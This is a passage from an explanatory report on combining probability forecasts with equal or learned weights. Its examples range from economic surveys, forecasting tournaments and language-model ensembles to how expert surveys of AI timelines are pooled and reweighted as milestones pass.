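| Equal weights | −1.15 | −1.64 |
| Learned weights, non-negative and summing to one | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Learned weights pulled towards equality | −1.15 | −1.19 |
| Equal weights on the ten with the best joint record | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| All weight on the best past forecaster | −2.64 | −2.65 |

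When all 20 forecasters were equally good, learned weights scored 0.16 nats per outcome worse than equal weights, because learning kept only about five forecasters on average and luck determined which ones. When half the forecasters were much noisier, learned weights scored 0.35 nats better than equal weights, even though learning still kept only about five.

The rule that averaged ten forecasters equally did well in both scenarios. It used the record only to decide whom to include, so a misleading record could not distort the relative weights of those included. But the results somewhat overstate the performance of both this rule and the pull towards equality. Diebold and colleagues chose the strength of the pull after seeing which worked best, and ten happens to be the number of good forecasters in the second scenario. Averages of six to nine forecasters did nearly as well there.

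### Inflation forecasts in the euro area

Diebold and colleagues then applied these methods to the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts of inflation over the following year. Of the 103 forecasters who took part between 1999 and 2019, they kept the 18 who never missed more than four surveys in a row. They filled the remaining gaps with the average forecast of people with similar records, and added an artificial 19th forecaster that always gives a uniform distribution. They estimated the weights from a moving window of 20 quarters and tested them on 75 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2019.

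| Method | Average log score | Average number of forecasters with weight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.98 | 18 |
| Learned weights, no further penalty | −1.88 | 3.5 |
| Learned weights with a squared penalty | −1.86 | 5.0 |
| Learned weights with an entropy penalty | −1.87 | 19 |
| Best equal average of four | −1.87 | 4 |
| Best equal average of up to four | −1.90 | 2.2 |
| Best single forecaster in hindsight | −2.02 | 1 |
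| Median forecaster | −2.17 | 1 |

Both penalties pull the weights towards equality, and their strengths were again the ones that worked best in hindsight. But the weights with no further penalty needed no such tuning and still beat the simple average by 0.10 nats per quarter, which means they gave the actual outcome about 10% more probability. An equal average of four well-chosen forecasters did as well, so most of the benefit came from choosing whom to include.

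Learned weights clearly beat the simple average here despite a short record, but they did so by correcting two particular errors. The simple average put too little probability on higher inflation before the financial crisis and too little on both extremes afterwards, and the learned pools shifted probability toward those outcomes in each period. They could also use the uniform forecaster, which the simple average did not include, so some of the gain may come from that safeguard rather than from recognizing skill. The 75 overlapping year-ahead forecasts cover only about 19 separate years, and Diebold and colleagues give no standard errors for the differences.

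The adapted version of Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) gained far more on this survey, but it also corrected the forecasts, and its test period included the inflation surge after the pandemic.

### Accuracy weights in forecasting tournaments

Geopolitical tournaments offer much longer records. In a US government tournament that began in 2010, teams competed to find how best to collect and combine probability judgments about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, analysed 694,442 of the project's forecasts, made by 9,480 people on 303 yes-or-no questions.

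He pooled them by a method from earlier work on the tournament. It uses only the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and multiplies two scores to get each forecaster's weight. One score reflects the forecaster's accuracy on questions that have already resolved, and the other how often they have updated their forecast on the current question. Both scores run from 0.1 to 1. The method then makes the weighted average more extreme, for example by moving 70% to 78%.

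These weights vary much less between forecasters than those of Bayesian model averaging (BMA). The least accurate forecaster gets a tenth of the weight of the most accurate one who updates equally often, no matter how long the record is. A forecaster with no resolved questions is weighted only by how often they update.

If we pick at random one event that happened and one that didn't, there is a 98.5% chance that the pooled forecast was higher for the one that happened. The pool did better than the logistic regressions and Bayesian networks that Martin tested, although he had expected the more complex networks to beat it. But he didn't compare it with equal weights, and his result combines the effects of accuracy, updating, recency and the final adjustment. A 2017 study of prediction polls by Atanasov and colleagues supports learned weights more directly. Su and colleagues report that it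 found an improvement from weighting people by their past accuracy and frequency of updating together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy either.

There is better evidence that skill persists. Martin summarizes a 2023 review by Atanasov and Himmelstein that ranked accuracy on earlier questions as the best predictor of a person's future accuracy. Next came closeness to the consensus, then behaviour such as frequent updating, then intelligence and personality, and finally tests of expertise. Several of these measures are available before any question resolves. In a smaller tournament with 153 people and ten questions, researchers without accuracy records still improved on a confidence-weighted average by using features such as how extreme a forecast was and how far it was from the consensus. Ten questions are too few to show that this works generally.

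### Pools of language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions, which makes it much easier to learn weights for them. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used forecasts from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects unresolved questions and scores the answers later. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered the same 1,000 or more yes-or-no questions. In each group they set aside the strongest model and combined the others in pairs, for 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

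Learned weights had a lower squared error than equal weights for 949 of the 1,121 pairs, or 85%. They matched or beat the group's strongest model 28% of the time, compared with 6% for equal weights. Estimation error should be very small here because there were at least 500 outcomes for every two weights, whereas the European survey had 20 outcomes for 19 weights.

However, these weights did not have to sum to one. In one group of older models, the best pair gave 0.53 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.13 to GPT-4o, so if both models give a probability of 60%, the pool gives about 40%. The rule was therefore also correcting models that assigned too high a probability to "yes", which no ordinary linear pool can do. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains over the strongest model, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. In seven other groups of mostly newer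 models, they summed to between 0.99 and 1.06.

Much of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the forecasts rather than from deciding which model to trust. Peng and colleagues tested a related explanation by recalibrating each model separately. The best recalibrated model equalled or beat the best pair in only two of the 16 groups, so combining two models did help. But they did not try equal weights on recalibrated forecasts, which would isolate the value of learned weights.

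The test was also easier than real forecasting. Peng and colleagues split the questions at random rather than by date, and related parts of the same question could appear in both the fitting and test sets. For example, the weights might be fitted on whether it rains in two cities and tested on whether it rains in only one of them. Peng and colleagues also used results on the test questions to pick each group's strongest model and best pair. The comparison across all 1,121 pairs avoids this selection problem, although many pairs share a model.

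Adding more models helped little. At least one pair matched or beat the strongest model in 11 groups, and at least one pool of three did so in 12. The number was 11 again for pools of four and five.

### When learning pays

Learned weights do best when there are many outcomes for each weight. The language-model study had many. The European survey had few, and the weights that succeeded there left out most of the forecasters. The tournament method avoids having too few outcomes per weight by using one formula for everyone, so adding forecasters adds no parameters to estimate.

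For learned weights to beat equal weights, past skill must also predict future skill, and it was a poor predictor in the hard-drive experiment. The tournaments suit learned weights better because accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate from one question to the next.

The forecasters' errors need to differ too. If ten people make nearly the same mistakes, every set of weights gives nearly the same forecast, so choosing among them gains little. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study of language models which found that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker models with more distinctive forecasts can add a lot to a pool.

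Equal weights are a sensible default when these conditions don't hold. They require no track record, a forecaster's lucky streak can't distort them, and they don't have to be re-estimated when circumstances change or a new forecaster joins.

But equal weights are not neutral, because whoever chooses the forecasters decides how much each point of view counts. Ten people who repeat one published estimate together get ten times the weight of someone who worked out an answer alone. If half the panel knows very little, that half still gets half the weight. In the simulation with noisy forecasters, equal weights scored 0.35 nats per outcome worse than weights learned from just 20 outcomes.

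### Shrinking towards equality

An analyst doesn't have to choose one or the other. A simple compromise gives a share $a$ to the learned weights and the rest to equal weights:

$$w_i=a\,\hat w_i+(1-a)\frac1N,\qquad a=\frac{T-N}{T-N+\kappa}.$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is forecaster $i$'s learned weight and $\kappa$ determines how quickly the analyst comes to rely on the record. For the regression weights in the ten-forecaster example, the best value of $\kappa$ is $(N-1)/g$, where $g$ is the fraction by which the error of equal weights exceeds that of the best weights. In this example $g$ is 0.150/0.133 − 1 = 0.125, so $\kappa$ is 72.

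| Past outcomes | Share given to learned weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6% | 0.149 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.148 |
| 50 | 36% | 0.144 |
| 82 | 50% | 0.142 |
| 200 | 73% | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.134 |

The compromise beats both equal and learned weights in every row, but with 20 outcomes it is only slightly better than equal weights. With the common shock, $\kappa$ rises to 342 and the learned weights should get only 3% after 20 outcomes.

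The Dirichlet prior does something similar for mixing proportions, since larger parameters keep them closer to equal. Diebold and colleagues show that their entropy penalty is equivalent to giving every forecaster the same Dirichlet parameter, above 1, and taking the peak of the posterior. In their simulations with 20 outcomes, the best-scoring parameters added up to about 124 when all forecasters were equally good and 21 when half were much noisier.

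Su and colleagues shrink the weights towards prior weights, which need not be equal and may reflect past accuracy. They also add a term that penalizes forecasts far from the current average. Suppose three forecasters predict inflation of 2%, 2% and 3.5%. That term alone would give them weights of 44%, 44% and 11%. Adding a moderate pull towards equality (a squared penalty with a strength of 1) changes these to 38%, 38% and 24%. Luo and colleagues' diversity term has the opposite effect to Su and colleagues' term because it favours the outlier. Neither term uses outcomes, so Su and colleagues' term also reduces the weight of an outlier who is right.

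Su and colleagues report that their method beat leading alternatives on Walmart sales and on American macroeconomic surveys. They also prove that its error shrinks at the same rate as the simple average's as the number of forecasters grows. This proof is reassuring about the risk of unequal weights, but it doesn't show that they help.

The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the forecasters differ in skill, which is hard to learn from a short record. With hundreds of resolved questions, an analyst can try several values of $\kappa$ on the earlier ones and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the later ones. If only a few questions have resolved, the analyst has to choose $\kappa$ by judgment or from similar panels with longer records, and it should be large unless there is good reason to expect large differences in skill.

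## How AI timeline surveys are pooled today

People who run surveys on when AI will match human workers have very little forecasting record to learn from, and they almost always weight respondents equally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The longest-running of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, kept the invitation vague about the topic, and paid participants; 15% responded.

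Some respondents are asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others are asked about *full automation of labor*, which means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

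AI Impacts also assigns each person one of two formats at random. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for full automation). In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each respondent provides three pairs of a year and a probability.

### From three answers to a curve

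In 2023, the median answers about HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format were 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. If one respondent gave exactly these answers, AI Impacts would fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a shape parameter and a scale parameter, by minimizing the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a median of 20 years comes within two percentage points of all three answers.

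The last step averages everyone's fitted probabilities for each year, which gives an equal-weight linear pool. The table applies this step to three invented respondents. The early one gives 2, 7 and 15 years for the three probabilities, the middle one 5, 20 and 50, and the late one 20, 50 and 100. The early, middle and late answers are the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the real answers, as reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

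| HLMI by | Early | Middle | Late | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 71% | 24% | 2% | 32% | 24% |
| 2043 | 96% | 50% | 9% | 52% | 50% |
| 2073 | 100% | 88% | 50% | 79% | 88% |

The forecasts disagree so much that other weights could put the pooled chance for 2043 anywhere from 9% to 96%.

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can't always pass through a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski found that when the curve fits badly, it tends to match two of the answers and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Under squared error, this change is about as large as moving a 50% forecast to 60%. Under KL divergence, the first change is 0.53 nats and the second is 0.02.

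Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. The pooled curve hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of distribution therefore matters little for an equal-weight pool of this size, although a fitted curve can badly misrepresent an individual's answers.

### Mean or median

Adamczewski also replaced the mean of the probabilities with their median. In the table above, the median starts below the mean and ends above it, and he found the same pattern for every milestone he examined. The median produces a narrower distribution because it ignores how far the extreme answers are from the rest. For example, among respondents in the fixed-years format, the mean probability of full automation within 20 years was 12%, but the median was 2%.

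Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work because a few enormous answers dominate. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Another candidate is the geometric mean of the odds, which for a yes-or-no event is the equal-weight logarithmic pool. It is sensitive to forecasts near 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. This is a practical problem here because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%.

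When Adamczewski capped the extreme answers before pooling, raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%, the logarithmic pool roughly matched the ordinary mean. He considers that cap too severe, because half the respondents were asked to name the years when the probability would reach 10% and 90%. He is also far from sure that the median is better than the mean, and chose it mainly because taking the median of the years or of the probabilities gives the same curve.

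### Tasks or occupations

The largest differences come from the choice of question. The table shows when each pool of the 2023 answers reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Questions | Curves and pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation | Gamma, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Flexible, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

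(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the 50% year of full automation. Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110.)

The last row changes several things at once, but some of their effects can be separated. In 2110, the HLMI curve is at 80% and the full-automation curve is at 50%, so an equal average would be 65%. Adamczewski's combined median reached 80% seven years earlier, so the early 80% date must come mostly from using the median. The 50% date, 2073, mainly reflects combining the two questions, because he gets nearly the same year with either method for each question on its own.

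In principle the two questions should get similar answers, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Adamczewski quotes two differences in how AI Impacts presented them. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption only for the HLMI question, and it asked the full-automation question after a series of questions about particular occupations. Neither difference obviously explains a gap of more than 60 years. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider only feasibility for both questions.

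Most readers see only the earlier of the 2023 survey's two dates, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. One gave both. The other six gave only the HLMI date, which in effect gave no weight to anyone who answered the other question.

### The latest ESPAI results

AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the pooled 50% dates for HLMI in all four editions.

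| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

In a passage quoted in Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, the 2023 paper gives 2060 as the 2022 result and 1,714 as the number of people whose answers went into the 2023 HLMI curve. Each person therefore had a weight of about 0.06%.

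The date for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is still 56 years after the HLMI date, and Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large.

Equal weights apply only to the people who answered. AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues until 2022 and from six since then, so the later pools represent a different population. In 2024 the response rate was 10%. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples. In 2023, people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier. Correcting that imbalance would make the pooled date somewhat earlier.

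### A median year with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. The institute also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*. Most of these superforecasters were in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of the US government tournament described earlier.

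For uncertain quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The headline figure is usually the median of the experts' 50th percentiles, so each expert again counts equally. Murphy and colleagues also build pooled distributions that include each expert's own uncertainty. Across all the questions where this is possible, 49% of the variation comes from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. Giving all the weight to one typical expert would therefore remove only about half of the variation.

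In April and May 2026, the panelists answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

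The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same condition.

Multiplying the medians gives an unconditional chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the product of two medians across a group need not equal the median of each person's product. Still, quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not places their forecast several years too early.

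ESPAI has no separate question about whether HLMI will ever arrive, and every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so the fitted curves assign no probability to "never". That is one reason to be careful when comparing ESPAI's 2042 with LEAP's 2050. LEAP's AGI should be easier to achieve than HLMI, because it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, yet its date is later. The respondents, survey dates and pooling methods also differ, so the two results don't show which difference matters most.

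### Weights set by judgment

Epoch AI, a research organization, used unequal weights when it combined judgment-based forecasts from five sources in a review of AI timelines. It gave Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.20 under equal weighting. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, got a higher weight than Metaculus, while AI Impacts' survey and the analysts Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra each got a lower one.

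When a pool weights sources instead of people, the hundreds of researchers in an ESPAI survey share a single weight, whereas Cotra has one to herself. That can be reasonable if she has studied the question closely and most respondents have not. But it is a judgment about expertise, made before the event has provided any evidence, and it has the same role as the starting weights in Bayesian model averaging (BMA).

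Adamczewski's combined curve also depends on a judgment of this kind. More people answered the HLMI question than the full-automation question, so he resampled the full-automation answers until both questions counted equally. Each person who answered the full-automation question therefore has more influence on the curve than each person who answered the HLMI question.

LEAP weights its sample of the general public to represent the US population, which corrects for who took part but not for forecasting skill. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress. Giving the accurate forecasters more weight would therefore probably change the public's pooled forecasts little. Moving all the weight from LEAP's experts to its superforecasters changes the conditional AGI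 date by only three years, compared with the 56-year gap between the answers to ESPAI's two questions.

### What the format does to reweighting

To learn weights from outcomes, an analyst needs to know which forecasts came from the same person. AI Impacts published all the 2023 responses in anonymized form, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. An outsider can compare one person's answers within an edition but can't link them to that person's answers in the next. Most respondents in a new edition may be first-time participants anyway. LEAP is better suited to learning weights, since 264 experts and superforecasters completed both its first wave in 2025 and its eighth in 2026.

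Even within one ESPAI edition, respondents answer different questions. To cover more topics, AI Impacts sends most questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, chosen at random. If a question goes to 10%, the chance that two given respondents both receive it is 1%. Two respondents' total log scores may therefore cover entirely different milestones, some much harder to predict than others.

#### Rewarding the wording

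A subtler problem is that answers depend on the question format. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability typically gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those who named a probability for each year typically gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% only after 40. For the job of retail salesperson, 2043 was the median 50% year under the fixed-years format but the 85th percentile under the other. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so these differences come from the wording rather than from what respondents knew.

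Because each person gets the same question format throughout, a rule that updates weights from outcomes could reward the format's effect as if it were skill. Suppose two respondents differ only in the format they received, and as a result one gives each of five milestones a 50% chance of happening within a given period while the other gives each 30%. If all five happen in that period, each one multiplies the odds favoring the first respondent by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian model averaging would then give the first respondent 93% of the pair's combined weight.

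An analyst can avoid this by comparing people only with others who received the same format. Random assignment also lets the analyst estimate the average effect of the wording and subtract it before scoring, much as Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS) corrects a forecaster's bias. Neither method determines which format gives the better forecast for HLMI itself.

#### Scoring answers that nobody gave

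The curve fitted to each respondent matters more when respondents are reweighted than in a large average. For example, the earliest answer from the middle respondent in the first table is a 10% chance within 5 years. The gamma curve gives a 5% chance within 3 years, but the respondent's actual belief could be anything from 0% to 10%. If the milestone hasn't happened after 3 years, the respondent's weight is multiplied by a number between 0.9 and 1, so the choice of curve barely matters. If it has happened, the multiplier could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, depending on the curve.

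The later part of the curve is just as uncertain. The same respondent gave a 90% chance within 50 years and said nothing about later years. The gamma curve leaves a 0.8% chance that HLMI takes more than a century, but someone who thinks there is a 10% chance it will never happen could have given the same three answers. Under the fixed-years format, at least 15% of respondents gave full automation a 0% chance at all three horizons, the last of which was 2073. Their answers give no information about whether or when it will happen after 2073, so the year 2843 in the pooled result depends partly on the curves analysts chose for them.

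Exact zeros cause trouble even when respondents state them explicitly. At least half of the respondents in that format gave full automation a 0% chance within 10 years. If it happened by then, BMA would permanently remove those respondents from the pool. Many may have meant "very unlikely" and rounded down, so an analyst might replace each zero with a small probability. Replacing it with 1% would leave them with ten times as much weight, relative to the other respondents, as replacing it with 0.1%.

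Some surveys don't collect probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers to choose a time range for AGI. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI more loosely than LEAP does, requiring a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Combining these groups gives 66% within five years, but this treats each person as certain of the range they picked, which would give anyone who picked the wrong one a log score of minus infinity.

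LEAP had a related problem with a question about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario. But panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match, and the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected its wording. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. An analyst could score that answer against the panel's eventual vote, but not as a probability of rapid progress.

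## Updating the weights of AI timeline forecasters

We can't yet score forecasts of when machines will match human workers, but we can already update the forecasters' weights using the fact that it hasn't happened and the many smaller milestones that AI systems have reached or missed. A limited search found no published study that uses such evidence to update the weights in an AI timeline survey after each outcome, so the calculations here are illustrations.

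### What non-arrival does to the weights

Suppose three forecasters gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 40%, 10% and 2% chance of arriving by a date that has now passed. It did not arrive, so the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome were 60%, 90% and 98%. If the forecasters started with equal weights, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) divides each of these probabilities by their sum, 2.48, to get new weights of 24%, 36% and 40%.

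With mixing proportions and a uniform Dirichlet prior, each forecaster starts with a count of 1. The outcome adds one count, split among the three in the ratio 24:36:40. The first forecaster's mean share is therefore (1 + 0.24)/(3 + 1) = 31%, and the others have 34% and 35%. The table also shows the result if HLMI had arrived.

| Chance given to arrival | BMA weight, no arrival | Mean share, no arrival | BMA weight, arrival | Mean share, arrival |
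|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 31% | 77% | 44% |
| 10% | 36% | 34% | 19% | 30% |
| 2% | 40% | 35% | 4% | 26% |

Non-arrival is weak evidence because all three forecasters thought it was the more likely result. It divides the odds of the first forecaster against the third by only 1.6, whereas arrival would have multiplied them by 20.

Until HLMI arrives, weight keeps moving towards forecasters who expected it later. Bayes' rule is still not biased against early forecasters, because their single large gain offsets, on average, the frequent small gains of late forecasters. The equal-weight pool gave arrival a 17% chance. If that probability was right, the first forecaster's weight had a 17% chance of rising to 77% and an 83% chance of falling to 24%, which averages out at the original third. A late forecaster's lead before arrival is therefore poor evidence of skill, since it would look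 the same if HLMI were a year away.

A real question from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows the same lopsidedness. The tournament asked superforecasters and domain experts whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If the two groups start with equal weights, superforecasters will have 52% of the weight if Bostrom does not affirm it by then, and domain experts will have 90% if he does.

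Updating the weights more often doesn't add evidence. If one forecaster gives HLMI a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and another says it never will, the first forecaster's weight relative to the second's falls by 5% with each year that passes without HLMI. After ten such years, it is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of what it was, the same as if the analyst had updated once, at the end, using the first forecaster's implied 40% chance of HLMI within ten years.

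The weights move slowly, as the example of the three invented ESPAI respondents from the previous section shows. Their 2023 answers put the 50% date 7, 20 and 50 years ahead. The table gives their BMA weights, calculated with the fitted gamma curves.

| Situation | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No HLMI by late 2026 | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| No HLMI by 2033 | 14% | 37% | 48% |
| No HLMI by 2043 | 3% | 34% | 63% |
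| HLMI arrives in 2034 | 59% | 35% | 6% |

Three years without HLMI have barely changed anything.

An analyst can get these results without computing weights. The respondents' equal-weight curve gave HLMI a 32% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 52% chance by 2043. If it hasn't arrived by 2033, the curve implies a (52 − 32)/(100 − 32) = 29% chance for the next ten years, which is also what the updated BMA weights give. Every published average of this kind therefore already contains the BMA update for non-arrival, and readers only have to drop the years that have passed and rescale the rest. Rescaling each respondent's curve separately and then averaging with equal weights would give 43%, because it doesn't reduce the weight of the early respondent, who gave HLMI a higher chance of arriving by 2033.

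Non-arrival can only push a fixed pool's 50% date later, and usually not by much. Suppose a pool gave HLMI a 3% chance within three years, and its cumulative probability curve rises by one percentage point a year near 50%. After three years without HLMI, its 50% date becomes about a year and a half later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a shift of about this size, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in a 2019 one (other accounts of the 2016 survey give 2061). But the difference between the two surveys' curves was not statistically significant, so the shift could be noise. Between the 2022 and 2024 editions of ESPAI, the 50% date moved 17 years earlier. Either the respondents were learning from something other than non-arrival, or the later editions reached different people.

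### Reweighting hypotheses instead of people

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, applies this kind of update to hypotheses about how hard AGI is to build. He treats the effort as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far. A trial can be a calendar year or a given increase in research effort or computing power.

The method needs a starting guess, $p$, for the chance that the first trial succeeds. After $n$ failures, a generalized form of Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a chance of

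$$\frac{1}{1/p+n}.$$

Suppose there has been one trial a year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and two hypotheses start with equal weight. The optimistic one gives the first year a 1 in 20 chance of success, and the pessimistic one gives it 1 in 300. Under the optimistic hypothesis, the chance of 70 failures by the end of 2025 is 19/20 × 20/21 × … × 88/89 = 19/89, or 21%. Under the pessimistic one it is 299/369, or 81%. The optimistic hypothesis's weight therefore falls from 50% to 21%. The failures also lower the chance of success that each hypothesis gives the next year, to 1 in 90 for the optimistic one and 1 in 370 for the pessimistic one. The weighted average is about 1 in 220.

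Seven decades of failure changed these weights more than three years changed those of the ESPAI respondents, mainly because the optimistic hypothesis predicted success much sooner. Failure barely shifts the weights between hypotheses that both made 70 years of it likely. For example, if two hypotheses put the annual chance of success at 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000, their weights move only from 50:50 to 46:54, so the forecast still depends heavily on the starting weights.

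### Scoring the milestones

The 2016 edition of ESPAI asked respondents to name the years by which each of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code, had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The median answers implied that about 9 tasks would be met in the first five and a half years. An informal scoring in February 2023 counted 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

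| Median forecast | Tasks | Met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The average quadratic score was 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Lengthening every predicted timeline by half would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them all by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers had the general pace about right. They were worse at predicting which tasks would come first, since a flat forecast of 31% for all 32 tasks, chosen with hindsight, would also have scored 0.21. The scoring was harsh, though, because it rounded every forecast between 10% and 49% down to 10%.

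Scores for median answers can't determine anyone's weight, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) has separate figures for two groups. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its accuracy report, reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022 and that 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI performance, three of them on test scores and one on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

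| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

With each group treated as one forecaster and each row as a yes-or-no event, the domain experts' probabilities multiply to 0.002 and the superforecasters' to 0.00003, a ratio of about 65. After four questions, Bayesian model averaging (BMA) would give the domain experts over 98% of the weight. But both groups underestimated all four results, and reweighting them cannot remove this shared error.

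Across all 38 questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The weights therefore depend on which questions the analyst counts. The AI questions seem the most relevant to AI timelines, but there are only four of them.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. An analyst could add such rules to the pool as forecasters. But a no-change rule applied to HLMI predicts that it will never arrive, so the rule would gain weight every year until HLMI arrived and then lose all of it.

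LEAP's early results resemble the XPT's. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems. If so, GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026.

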